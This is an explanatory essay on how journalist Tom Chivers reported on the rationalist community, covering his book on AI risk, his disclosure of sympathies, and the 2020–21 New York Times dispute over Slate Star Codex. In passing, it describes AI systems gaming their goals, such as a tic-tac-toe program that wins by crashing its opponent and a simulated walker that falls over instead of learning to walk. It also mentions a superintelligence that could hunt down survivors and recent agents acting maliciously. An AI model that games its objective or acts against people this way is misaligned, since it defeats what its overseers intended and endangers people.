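# How Tom Chivers reports on the rationalists: sympathy, disclosure and critical distance

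## Who is Tom Chivers, and how did he gain the rationalists' trust?

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), portrays the rationalists, a community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and the web. Its members try to reason more accurately than people usually do, and many of them fear that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Chivers does not belong to the community, but he likes its members, says so in print, and treats their arguments as possibly true. This raises the old question of whether a reporter can be fond of the people he covers and still tell readers what they need to know about them.

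### The rationalists and their worry

The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who made his name on the mailing lists of the early web, where people discussed cryonics and uploading brains to computers. As Chivers (2020) tells it, the young Yudkowsky wanted superintelligent AI as soon as possible because he expected it to end disease, hunger and death. Some time between 2000 and 2002 he changed his mind, because he came to think that a machine cleverer than people would not necessarily do what they want.

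Eliezer Yudkowsky started a blog in 2006 to answer critics who told him that a really intelligent machine would know the right thing to do. To explain why a machine's intelligence would differ from a person's, he had to explain what rational thinking is and how human thinking departs from it. At one point he wrote about two dozen posts on natural selection to make one fairly minor point about something else. The whole series, known as the Sequences, came to a million words, and the edited ebook has about 600,000.

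Yudkowsky uses "rationality" in two senses. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that match the world. Instrumental rationality means choosing the action most likely, given what you know, to get you what you want. Rationalists do much of their talking on LessWrong, a web forum whose name describes their aim. Their other main meeting place was Slate Star Codex, the blog of a Bay Area psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. He wrote about antidepressant studies and why people disagree, along with occasional short stories, until he deleted the blog in June 2020 in a dispute with the New York Times. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, overlaps so heavily with the rationalists that Chivers says his book is about both.

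The argument about AI is that a computer system pursues the goal its makers gave it, which may not be what they wanted. The system doesn't have to be malicious or conscious. Chivers' book gives a small example. Researchers evolved programs that played tic-tac-toe against each other, and one program began placing its moves billions of squares away from the actual board. Its opponent crashed trying to model a board that size, so the first program won by default without playing well. If a system far more capable than any person were in charge of something important, its intelligence would make it better at reaching its goal but wouldn't give it a kinder one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this independence of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis. The usual illustration is a superintelligent manager of a paperclip factory that covers the Earth in paperclips. Chivers says such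 a machine could perhaps work out what we really meant, but nobody would have told it to care. The argument for catastrophe also depends on machines this capable arriving and their builders getting the goal wrong, both of which Chivers thinks are plausible. In a 2024 interview, *Tom Chivers*, he summed up the book's verdict by saying that death by AI is "not a crazy thing to worry about".

The book's original title comes from Yudkowsky's best-known line about AI. He wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for you, but that your body consists of atoms it "can use for something else". People would die as a by-product. In *Book Review* (2019), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares this to how humans wiped out woolly mammoths and moas while pursuing other things.

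Readers who did not know the rest of the sentence it came from misunderstood the hardback's title. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who helped Chivers with the book, said that "loads" of people assumed it was about AI being good. The paperback was called *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021, Chivers said that a new editor had taken over between the two editions and felt that the book was more about the community than about AI. He deferred to her because he knew "sod-all about the publishing industry". His "starkly honest" guess was that the hardback had sold poorly and she hoped a new title would help. A few people thought he had written a second book. The editor's view of the book was close to Chivers's own early one. Live Forever Club's *Tom Chivers*, a short biography from before publication, lists the book as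 *The Rationalists*.

### From a book review to a book

Chivers has studied more philosophy than most reporters. He took a first-class degree in the subject at the University of Liverpool, then a master's at the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London. He worked for the Daily Telegraph from 2007 to 2014 and afterwards for BuzzFeed UK. The Royal Statistical Society gave him its prize for statistical excellence in journalism in 2018 and 2020. The novelist Terry Pratchett once told him that he was "far too nice to be a journalist".

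Chivers had never thought about AI risk until he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph, around 2014. Bostrom's central point is the gap between what you tell a machine to do and what you want it to do. Chivers told Spencer Greenberg in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), a long podcast interview, that many reviewers had missed it and made jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Chivers understood the point in his own review, and Crowley, who worked at Google, emailed to say so. Chivers remembers him calling the piece "not dreadful".

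Crowley suggested some reading. Chivers was taken with Yudkowsky's essay on the philosopher David Chalmers and consciousness, moved on to Slate Star Codex, and by about 2015 had read the Sequences. He liked the way they started from fairly uncontroversial ideas and followed the implications until a whole set of beliefs fell apart. In 2016, at what he calls "peak obsession", he was reading the entire Slate Star Codex archive when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky had argued on Facebook that Go was a better test of general ability than chess, because a program cannot win at it by brute calculation. Chivers gave this idea a good deal of space in an article for BuzzFeed.

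A literary agent in London had been buying Chivers lunches for some time and telling him to write a book, though neither of them knew what it should be about. After the AlphaGo article, the agent suggested the rationalists because "they sound fascinating". Chivers agreed, partly because he had already read so much of their work. When BuzzFeed UK made cuts in late 2017 and offered voluntary redundancy, he took it because he had a book to write and there was a fair chance he would lose his job anyway.

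The order of events helps explain why the rationalists trusted Chivers. About two years before anyone suggested a book, he had shown in print that he could state the argument correctly, and the first approach came from the rationalists' side. He also began reporting as an admirer, having spent a couple of years reading the community's main texts for pleasure.

### Access, up to a point

Chivers flew to California, stayed in "a grim Airbnb above a nightclub in Berkeley", and tried to persuade people to talk to him. Some agreed, and Crowley guided and helped him. At meetups in Berkeley and London, people sat down with a pizza and, with almost no small talk, began discussing AI risk or whether we live in a simulation. They didn't respond well to his nervous jokes. At one London meetup that lasted an hour and a half, people spent about an hour settling the rules for who could speak when.

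His interviewees were blunt with him, too. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked why he wanted to write the book and, when he gave two incompatible answers, asked which one he meant. Buck Shlegeris, another researcher, told him that a book on the topic could be very good, and that Shlegeris would be confident of it if he could take over Chivers' body and write it himself. Chivers decided that they cared more about being correct than about smoothing things over, and that they weren't being hostile. He says it took him about half an hour to adjust.

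The two most famous rationalists kept their distance from Chivers. Yudkowsky refused an interview and agreed only to answer technical questions (by email, according to Chivers; by Skype, according to Aaronson's review). In one answer, he said most people are not clever enough to apply utilitarianism case by case and should follow rules instead, and Chivers understood that this included him.

Alexander, who has a reputation for great kindness, was stand-offish as well, though he did agree to an informal conversation. His own account in *Links For July* (2021) suggests why he might have been on edge. His girlfriend at the time had brought a robot baby, the sort schools use to teach pupils how hard infants are to look after, and it cried if she left it alone. When Chivers visited, the couple had to convince him that they were normal people with an unrelated reason for having a robot baby, and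 not members of a "robot cult". Chivers did not dwell on it in the book, which Alexander called "very gracious of him".

Chivers has since said that he never had an all-access pass to the community and stayed on its fringe. He pictures rationalism as a set of circles. The outermost circle holds people who once read a Slate Star Codex post and quite liked it. In his picture, Yudkowsky, Alexander and a couple of others are in the innermost circle, in a room playing a philosophical version of Dungeons & Dragons. Chivers places himself somewhere in the middle and calls himself "rationalist-adjacent". His book therefore relies heavily on people who were willing to talk, meetups open to outsiders, and a very large public archive. He knew the figures at the centre mostly through what they had published.

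### Why the rationalists feared reporters

Chivers told Greenberg that he was most surprised by the community's streak of paranoia about the press, though he came to think it reasonable. In his view, many rationalists lack the social filter that stops other people from saying something merely because it seems true. One might remark, as a narrow point about organisation, that the Wehrmacht was an efficient army and that there are lessons in how it was run. Many listeners will hear praise for the Nazis, and the speaker, who has made many other remarks that felt just the same, will have no idea why this one caused an uproar. People who cannot predict which remarks will cause outrage tend to protect themselves by not talking to journalists at all.

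Chivers gave a second reason in UnHerd, a British comment site, in June 2020. The rationalists' forums let people argue politely for almost any position, and a tiny share of users write most of the comments on any website. A reporter who wanted to do a hatchet job could present a few appalling comments as typical. Greenberg's simpler theory was that rationalists explain their ideas at length, and the journalist then writes about their oddest customs. Chivers partly agreed. He had included polyamory in his own book because it is more common among rationalists than elsewhere and he did not see how to leave it out.

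Rationalists tend to assume that journalists are out to destroy people, which Chivers calls incomplete. When he wrote about charities that told parents of autistic children to avoid vaccines, he intended to damage those charities and thought he was right to. But a reporter who sincerely believes that a group is dangerous will do it as much harm as a cynic would, so the rationalists' protection depended on whether the reporter understood them.

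### The $1,000 bet

While researching the book, Chivers introduced himself under his own name on the Slate Star Codex subreddit, a discussion board for the blog's readers, and invited questions. Some people suggested meetups he could attend. One user warned the others off, saying the book would be a hatchet job. The user wrote that any published piece would be "hugely negative" towards the community, and asked whether anyone would bet against that.

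Alexander bet a sceptic $1,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, with an independent judge to decide. Chivers has told the story twice, and the versions differ on who proposed the wager. In the podcast, Alexander offers the bet after saying that he has spoken to Chivers and found him a reasonable guy. In the UnHerd essay, the sceptic offers it and Alexander accepts. The essay is the better evidence because it is earlier and quotes the sceptic's post. Chivers doesn't name the sceptic in either account. Alexander won, and Chivers recalls the loser conceding on the subreddit a couple of years later and promising to pay.

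The bet doesn't show that Alexander trusted Chivers much. If the stakes were equal, he only had to think a hugely negative book less likely than not, and he would still have won if the book were mildly critical. He could take the bet and remain guarded in person, as he did. The sceptic's side is more telling, because at least one reader of the blog was prepared to risk $1,000 that a journalist who turned up politely, under his own name, was planning an attack.

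Others shared that reader's suspicion. An effective altruist told Chivers over a drink in London that everyone had been nervous before the book came out. In a 2019 LessWrong *Discussion thread* about the book, one member was "somewhat impressed by how it came out given the suspicion many people had". Chivers had not expected this suspicion, and the warning about a hatchet job hurt him because he thought of himself as quite a nice guy. He later said that being suspicious of journalists is probably a wise place to start.

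## How does he treat strange arguments, and what does he tell readers about his sympathies?

In late 2020, after the book came out, Chivers told Anti-Apocalyptus, a newsletter on effective altruist topics, that in his work he tries to find out what is true and to persuade people who don't already agree with him. He admitted that both aims sound obvious, but he thinks that in a lot of opinion journalism, writers only tell readers what they already believe and how stupid the other side is.

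### Stating the argument before judging it

Chivers starts from the principle of charity, a rule from Slate Star Codex. As he explained in UnHerd in June 2020, if you can't see how anyone could believe something so stupid, you may have failed to understand it. So he first restates a view in a form its holders would accept. He seems to have managed this with AI risk. Peter McCluskey, mostly an insider among the rationalists since 2012, found the book's explanation of it well organised and simple enough for a broad audience.

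For example, when the journalist Ian Leslie (2023) asked Chivers in *A.I. risk for dummies* why a machine would want to destroy us, part of his answer was about schools. Suppose a government rewards schools for every pupil who gets a grade from A to C in the exams English pupils sit at 16. Counting those pupils was a decent way to judge a school before the reward, but afterwards teachers concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D and neglect the rest. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The teachers pursue the number even though they know and care about what the government really wanted, whereas a machine might have only the number. Chivers also described a simulation in which researchers evolved programs to travel from one point to another. The winner grew into a very tall tower with weights on top and fell over in the right direction,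 without ever learning to walk.

A reader who thinks killer machines are silly can accept all this about schools, but then has to explain why it wouldn't apply to computers. The example shows only how machines could miss the point of their instructions, though. Extinction also requires a machine powerful enough to make that mistake fatal, and Chivers relied largely on researchers' forecasts for that part of the argument.

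Chivers asks whether a claim is true before he asks whether it is odd. In his review, Aaronson praised him for judging ideas "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". Chivers weighs conflicting evidence to decide what is true. Someone once told him that he never seems to reach a conclusion, which he found "quite flattering".

### Writing for people who disagree

Chivers cites his article on why unconscious bias training doesn't work as an example of his own persuasive writing. Many readers will think it claims that racism isn't a problem. He worries about racism too, and his point was that the training won't fix it.

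His model for this kind of writing is Scott Alexander. In a February essay, Chivers (2021) picked out the words "I understand concern" from Alexander's post defending billionaires' charity. Alexander was telling readers who fear the power of the very rich that their fear is reasonable, before asking them to consider what a campaign against such giving would do to charities. When Alexander wrote about free speech, which many on the left regard as a right-wing cause, he used the case of a woman whose Bush-supporting boss fired her over a bumper sticker for the Democrats.

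Chivers "nervously" admitted that Alexander had changed his mind about why so few women work in technology. Sexist attitudes once kept women out of nearly every profession. Women now make up half of new medical and law students, but only about 20% of engineers. Within medicine, they are a large majority of psychiatrists but a minority of radiologists. If discrimination were the whole explanation, radiologists would have to be much more sexist than psychiatrists. Alexander thinks that women are, on average, more interested in working with people and men in working with things. Chivers concluded only that discrimination alone can't explain the gap, a more modest claim than Alexander's and one the figures support better. Alexander also changed his mind in the other political direction, convincing him that trigger warnings are good.

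In his March 2021 session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chivers said that one of his articles might reach tens of thousands of people, or a few hundred thousand if it did really well, but that he didn't know whether it changed the minds of even 1% of them. The readers who write to say he persuaded them are a biased sample.

A writer who wants to persuade may also be tempted to leave out whatever doesn't help their case. Chivers sometimes guards against this by putting a numerical forecast in an article, so that readers can check him later. He told the forum that his forecasts "absolutely stink". He makes them at the end of a day of interviews, with a five o'clock deadline.

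### Is it a cult, and would that settle anything?

Part 7 of the book, "The Dark Sides", covers the charges against the community. Chivers asks whether the rationalists are a cult and concludes that they aren't. He gives a separate chapter to the claim that you can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth. He is right to separate the two topics, because a group could be a cult and still be right about the danger from AI, which depends on the machines and not on how the group's members treat one another.

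In *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, the futurist David Wood (2019) describes the critics this chapter answers. They make a real argument, that superintelligence is far off or easy to control, but they also dismiss the people who worry about it as egotistical, or as only philosophers, physicists or businesspeople. Calling those people a cult is the extreme version of this dismissal.

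Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by how someone came to believe it. Suppose a man who hates his neighbour rings the fire brigade to say the neighbour's house is burning. His hatred has no effect on the house, and anyone in the street can ignore him and look for smoke. But the operator has only his word, so for her the hatred is evidence, because it makes a false report more likely.

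You can check the argument about targets and schools yourself, so it doesn't matter whether Yudkowsky is vain. But when a researcher has a hunch that human-level AI is 20 years away, you have to rely on their judgement, so it is fair to ask what they stand to gain. Chivers has often used such hunches. In *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023), an episode of The Studies Show, the podcast he hosts with the science writer Stuart Ritchie, he defended the case for worry while Ritchie played the sceptic. One listener to the show complained that the hosts had been "extremely credulous" towards people with a strong interest in overstating AI's progress. The listener pointed out that the same industry had promised truckers would be obsolete by then.

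That is a fair complaint, and a forecasting tournament that another listener cited gives some idea of how much it matters. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3.9%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, put it at 0.38%. Even if self-interest explained the whole gap, the remaining risk would be about a tenth of the experts' figure, which would still deserve some attention. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction among those they considered.

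A believer's record counts in the same way. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), which covers Yudkowsky's latest book, mentions his earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. The failed prediction gives good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it doesn't bear on his reasoning about goals.

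People still judge the belief in AI doom by its source. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball calls AI doom a story that the AI industry has imposed. If companies profit from the story, their forecasts deserve suspicion, but the profit motive doesn't show that their machines are safe. Ball's account also doesn't fit the history well, since Yudkowsky was already worried by 2002, long before today's AI companies existed.

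Chivers' answer on the cult question needs more qualification now than in 2019. In August 2025 Ozy Brennan, an insider, called the community as a whole "remarkably functional" in Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* but some groups within it wildly dysfunctional. Brennan partly blames the Sequences, which seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve all your problems. One such group is the Zizians, vegan anarchist transhumanists whom The Browser's *Rationalist Life* links to six violent deaths. Leslie argued in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that the extreme groups attract anxious over-thinkers, and that the rationalist principle of taking ideas seriously then leads them to extremes. Chivers likes the rationalists largely because they take ideas seriously. His "no" still looks right for the community as a whole, but no single answer could cover every small group inside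 it.

### What he tells readers about himself

In his June 2020 essay, Chivers discloses his sympathy before he describes what is good about Slate Star Codex: "I should declare an interest at this point: I'm a huge fan of SSC." He discloses a more personal tie only in the last paragraph, where he reveals that Alexander took the $1,000 bet. The reveal makes a good punchline, but it also means that readers had finished his defence of Alexander before they learned of the tie.

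Chivers was franker in the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus. Asked about his favourite thinkers, he named Paul Crowley, his guide to the community, and Anna Salamon, another rationalist. He said that when he disagrees with either of them, his first reaction is "well, then I'm probably wrong". This is more useful to a reader than the word "fan" because it shows how he reacts when he disagrees with a source, though most of the newsletter's readers didn't need the warning.

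Chivers also discloses his own fear in the book, rather than posing as a detached observer of other people's fears. According to a review quoted by his publisher, Hachette UK, he told the head of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques, "I'm scared for my children".

Chivers doesn't count himself a rationalist, as his picture of the circles implies. He also doesn't call himself an effective altruist, because he doesn't think he gives enough to charity to deserve the label. He had a small monthly direct debit to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per pound, and promised to double it when he had finished answering questions.

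### Pascal's mugging

Unlike many rationalists, Chivers donates to GiveWell's malaria and deworming charities rather than to AI safety. But he accepts that the arithmetic behind their choice is legitimate. If the future could hold 100 trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average, far more than most people could save in any other way.

This reminds Chivers of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A man in the street asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so he offers a billion times as much, and then a trillion. If the wallet holds £50 and you think there is a one in a billion chance that he will keep the last promise, handing it over would return £50,000 on average. He can always name a bigger sum, so unless your disbelief grows as fast as his promises,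 at some point you would gain on average by handing over the wallet. Chivers thinks this is obviously silly and sometimes wonders whether people who work on AI risk have fallen for something similar.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Chivers was misusing the term. It applies to chances below about one in a trillion, with stakes possibly larger than anything achievable in the reachable universe. The reader suggested "cause robustness" (a worry about shaky estimates) or "conjunctive arguments" (a worry about long arguments in which every step has to hold) as better names for his concern.

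The reader is right about the odds. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the average toll is about 80 million people alive now, even without counting the unborn. But Chivers' worry makes more sense when applied to one person's donation. Suppose $100 million of research would lower the risk by one percentage point. A gift of $100 would pay for a millionth of that research and lower the risk by one in 100 million. This is still 10,000 times the reader's threshold, so it isn't a mugging. I made up the percentage point, though, and a real donor would have to do much the same.

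Someone who buys bed nets knows roughly how many lives the money will save. Chivers gave a similar reason for his choice, saying he was confident that his money would make a difference against malaria but doubted that it would make a difference to large research institutes.

### Defending journalists to people who fear them

Chivers also disagrees with the community about journalism. A month after the New York Times published its article on Slate Star Codex, he told the forum that he suspected journalism wasn't popular there, but that he thought it really important. He conceded that he had got that affair badly wrong. He still held that reporters who damage people are "usually trying to do good", as he was with the quack charities, though he often disagrees with them about what good is. In his view, they rarely hide facts on purpose. More often they see a fact that helps the other side as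 an enemy soldier and attack it without thinking. But he called the habit of measuring a story's impact by the number of resignations "kind of icky".

Chivers thinks much of what goes wrong in journalism comes from working conditions. A daily paper has nothing at 11 in the morning and by 9 at night has filled enough pages for a medium-sized novel. Its reporters may have a few hours to become passable experts on a subject, and nobody has time for a full fact-check. Many reporters are also bad with numbers. A thousand deaths a day from malaria matter more than one murder in Britain, but a paper that led with malaria every morning would lose its readers to a rival that didn't. Given all this, he thinks journalism does a pretty good job of giving people a rough picture of reality. Without it, he argued, citizens would have little idea what their government was doing and little power to stop it.

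The point about deadlines is easy to verify, but his view of his colleagues' motives is harder to assess, because he is a journalist vouching for other journalists and offered only his experience as evidence.

### Talking about AI risk, from 2021 to now

Someone on the forum asked Chivers how openly effective altruists should talk about AI risk. He answered with "weirdness points", an idea already familiar there. People will put up with only so much strangeness before they stop taking you seriously, the idea goes, so you should choose which strange views to raise. AI risk uses up many more points than deworming. He thought you could still bring it up if you showed that you had reached it by the same reasoning that led you to bed nets. Hiding it would be worse, because you would seem to be "doing a scientology" by keeping the strange beliefs behind a friendly front.

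The questioner's test case was a big sponsored event that would recommend three charities. Chivers really likes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, but he would leave it out. Newcomers would already be hearing that they should stop giving to Cancer Research UK and fund infectious-disease work in Africa, and he would take them one step at a time. This is close to hiding the weird part. The difference is presumably whether you answer honestly when a newcomer asks what else you worry about.

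By the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Chivers made the case more strongly. He told Leslie that AI researchers tend to give a 5% to 15% chance of a very bad outcome, that Alexander's figure was 33%, and that even the sceptic Gary Marcus thought a 1% chance would deserve attention. These probabilities are far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. Chivers said that algorithmic bias is a real problem, but that this doesn't make talk of catastrophe insane or a distraction.

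He also agreed with Leslie that AI is a bigger existential threat than climate change. He said that on mainstream forecasts, the typical person in 2100 will be better off than the typical person in 2000, though worse off than if the climate hadn't warmed. An AI, he said, could hunt down survivors. The comparison is a little uneven, because he judged climate change mainly by its central forecast and AI by one of its worst outcomes. But he acknowledged that a runaway greenhouse effect was possible and still thought extinction from warming very unlikely, so comparing worst cases probably wouldn't have changed his ranking.

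In the 2024 interview, his last known statement on the subject, Chivers still thought the worry reasonable. It seems less weird to voice today. In September 2026 general readers could find the odds of doom explained in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), along with the finding of that year's International AI Safety Report that current systems can't make humanity lose control. The same article mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. One of the podcast's listeners had argued in 2023 that if superintelligent AI would be so terrible, slightly less intelligent AI ought to be doing harm already, and that there had been "zero real world harms", but that part of the sceptics' case is now out of date.

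## What happened when he vouched for another reporter?

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, contacted Chivers while planning an article about Slate Star Codex. One theme would be how well the rationalists had predicted the course of the Covid pandemic. Metz had read the blog and admired its range, and Chivers found him "totally reasonable". Chivers gave him an on-the-record interview and encouraged rationalists to talk to him too, if they felt comfortable, because he wanted the article to include some friendly voices. Chivers later recalled that he had also done his best to reassure Alexander that Metz was acting in good faith. His assurance probably mattered a lot to the rationalists, because they had once feared a hatchet job from him and hadn't got one.

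In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) describes doing much the same in America. He spent many hours answering Metz's questions and just as many urging rationalists to talk to him. Some agreed and some refused, and a few were livid that Aaronson had passed on their email addresses without asking.

### The surname

Then Metz emailed Chivers to say that his editors wouldn't let him write the article without Alexander's real name. The blogger used only his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander, a psychiatrist, explains that patients who could read his daily thoughts would end up in too personal a relationship with him. He also feared for his safety. When the Times still insisted on using his name, he deleted the blog and left a single post explaining why. By his count, 513,000 people read it, and about 8,000 signed a petition asking the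 paper to respect his wishes. Some of his supporters turned against Metz, who wrote in his article that they had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

Chivers' first essay on the affair appeared in UnHerd that week. He argued that the blog's openness made it easy to attack, and not only through its comment section. Alexander had written a very long explanation of the neoreactionaries, who want hereditary kings in place of democracy, and then a very long rebuttal. People read the explanation and decided he was a neoreactionary. He had also written that Donald Trump was terrible but not openly racist, and people decided he supported Trump. A good statement of an opponent's view looks like agreement when it is quoted out of context, which is how a false accusation could arise, though each accusation still needs checking.

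Chivers also saw no public interest in publishing the surname. If a paper had named a psychiatrist to expose him as a racist, Chivers would have disagreed, but he could have followed the reasoning. This article was going to praise the blog, and naming its author would help the people trying to ruin him find him. One of them had already phoned Alexander's clinic, pretending to be a patient, to try to get him fired. Chivers was fair about the weak points in his case. He is wary of people who say the internet makes them unsafe, and he admitted that he had once worked out the surname himself from clues on the blog, something he called "mildly creepy".

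Metz gave his side in March 2024 to Zack M. Davis, a rationalist blogger. In Davis's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz argued that Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and that a newspaper leaves out facts about such a person only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. He considered any conflict between the use of Alexander's real name and the ethics of psychiatry to be Alexander's problem. Metz had found the name in less than five minutes, and he thought the Times "ceases to serve its purpose" if it leaves out what is obvious.

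The five minutes Metz took to find Alexander's name matter less than he suggests. He started from the blog, but a patient would start from the name and might never learn that there is a blog, as one reader pointed out under the interview. Alexander worried about patients finding the blog by searching for his name, which an article in the Times would have made easy.

Gideon Lewis-Kraus's July 2020 article about the affair in The New Yorker is a direct test of whether a reporter needed the name, because he didn't print it. He was mostly critical of Silicon Valley's overreaction, and as a former writer for the Times Magazine he thought it ludicrous that anyone at the Times would order an attack on a niche blogger. The economist David Friedman, a regular on the blog, still called the piece "reasonably fair" in his *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*. Metz told Davis he didn't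 think The New Yorker had been fair to his point of view.

### The article, and Chivers' second essay

Alexander left his job, set up his own practice and went back to blogging under his full name in early 2021. His name was therefore no longer at issue when the Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" on 13 February. In the article, Metz called the blog "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and described it as a possible route to extreme views. He quoted Friedman praising the civil conversation there between people who disagreed, then added that the voices also included white supremacists and neo-fascists. According to Aaronson, the article never mentioned that many rationalists had been right about Covid early on, although Metz had told him the previous June that this was one reason he wanted to write it.

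Chivers replied three days later. He declined to say whether the article was a hatchet job, but he thought it came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". His main example was a sentence about Charles Murray.

He also cited a 2019 survey of the blog's readers, in which liberals and social democrats outnumbered conservatives by eight to one. Only slightly more readers called themselves alt-right or neoreactionary than Marxist. These figures make it very hard to describe the readership as right-wing. They are weaker evidence about whether the blog moves people to the right, because they don't show what readers believed before they found it, and a small group could have moved a long way. Aaronson says that Alexander talked some readers out of voting for Trump, but neither he nor Metz had numbers on how many readers changed their views.

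Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and a rationalist, told Davis she had advised Metz to check the "gateway" claim against the blog's surveys, surveys of other populations, or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz's article presented her advice as a demand that he "prove statistically which side was right", and said she felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters. Metz answered that he had checked everything with Piper before publication and that she objected only afterwards.

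Most of Chivers' essay is about why people see Alexander as dangerous, and he argues it is because Alexander persuades people. If politics is a fight between Team A and Team B, a loud supporter of Team B does Team A little harm, because nobody on Team A listens to him. Alexander talks to Team A as a member, in its own language, and some of them come away less sure of their side. To a committed partisan, that makes him worse than an enemy: "He's not a foreigner, he's a traitor." Chivers offers himself as proof that Alexander's approach works, since the blog had left him less certain about a lot of things.

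This is a good guess about how partisans feel, but Chivers didn't show that it explains Metz's article. The journalist Matthew Yglesias offered a milder explanation in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*. He wrote that people in progressive circles think it rude to dispute a claim made in the fight against racism or sexism without an overwhelming reason. Rationalists deliberately ignore social cues when they argue. On this account, Alexander's critics are reacting to bad manners, and he would annoy them even if he never changed anyone's mind.

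### The Murray sentence

Murray is a political scientist best known for co-writing *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and identified Murray as someone who claims that race and IQ are linked. In the next sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people.

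The first of these posts dates from May 2016. Assistant Village Idiot (2016), a blog that quoted it at the time, gives its title as "Three Great Articles On Poverty, and Why I Disagree With All Of Them". Alexander says there that Murray is the only public figure he can think of who shares his quadrant on a chart of opinions. Both doubt that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky can learn to code, and Alexander suspects that Murray isn't very hopeful about the trucker's children either. Neither would attribute all class differences to heredity. Murray's solution is a guaranteed basic income, and Alexander writes, "I guess that's mine too". By the time of his follow-up, Slate Star Codex's *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree With Each Other* (2016), Alexander had become slightly more optimistic about relieving extreme poverty but still favoured giving people money.

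The passage about Murray doesn't mention race, and Chivers says the rest of the post doesn't either. Readers would almost certainly have thought it did, so the Times's sentence was misleading.

Some of Alexander's defenders made his agreement with Murray sound blander than it was. Alexander himself says that they both wanted to give poor people a stable income instead of telling them to learn to code. Yglesias mentions only the basic income. But in the passage Alexander takes it for granted that heredity explains some of the difference between classes, which is why Aaronson calls the position "hereditarian leftism". Chivers was more exact, saying that the two men agreed that poverty has a genetic component and adding that it surely must. Metz could have printed that description, which would have been accurate but still uncomfortable for Alexander.

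When Davis raised the objection, Metz replied that what he wrote was true and that people could interpret it in different ways. He said Alexander and the community often discussed race and IQ, or danced around them, and that he had done a lot of reporting that never made it into the article. That may well be true of Alexander's work as a whole, but the post Metz chose doesn't support it. Yglesias found the choice odd, because Alexander's controversial writing about race isn't hard to find. Yglesias quotes a calculation that the money people spent on bus fares to Black Lives Matter protests could have saved ten times as many black lives as the protests did, if given to a malaria charity.

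After the article came out, Topher Brennan posted screenshots of a private email that Alexander allegedly sent in 2014. According to *Weekend reading*, a newsletter by the technology journalist Eric Newcomer, the email suggests that Alexander may believe in "human biodiversity", the idea that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, which many people regard as racism under a new name. The email also includes a request never to tell anyone. Brennan has since deleted the screenshots, but he told Newcomer that they were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment on them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Human biodiversity part 4 astral codex ten*, one of Alexander's defenders pointed out that the email describes neoreactionary writing as endless garbage with a few tiny nuggets of gold.

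If the email is genuine, Metz's suspicions were better founded than his article showed. Newcomer thinks the email supports Metz's decision to look at the people the blog attracted. The email doesn't make the Murray sentence any more accurate, because that sentence was about a post on poverty.

### Other journalists disagree

Yglesias called the article "terrible". He took Metz to be arguing that influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, that some of its posts offend progressives, and that Silicon Valley is therefore a hotbed of racism and sexism. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* adds that tech companies had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms, so any attempt to influence them had failed. Robby Soave went further in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, calling the article "a lazy hit piece".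 He too had expected something balanced, and now thought he had been naive.

Alexander believed the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for the protest, but he asked readers not to cause trouble for Metz, who he suspected had been under pressure from the paper. In *My New Band Is*, Elizabeth Spiers rejects the claim of retaliation. Spiers read Slate Star Codex and co-founded Gawker, a gossip site that a tech billionaire spent $10 million to put out of business. She says a Times reporter is probably working on six other stories and has no particular interest in getting anyone. In 17 years in journalism, she only once saw someone assign a piece intending it to be negative, a tiny celebrity item at a Murdoch tabloid. She argues that an article can be negative without being a hatchet job, though she accepts that this one lacked depth and may have oversimplified because it was short.

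Spiers' experience counts against a plot, but a reporter with no grudge can still write a misleading sentence. In The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, Tanner Greer says he thinks the article misrepresented the blog but that talk of a hatchet job is silly. Reporters have to cut a huge subject down to one story, and a reporter in a hurry, writing about people he barely knows, will use a story he already has. Greer quotes a former Times editor who said that reporters there often had to find material to match a narrative set in advance.

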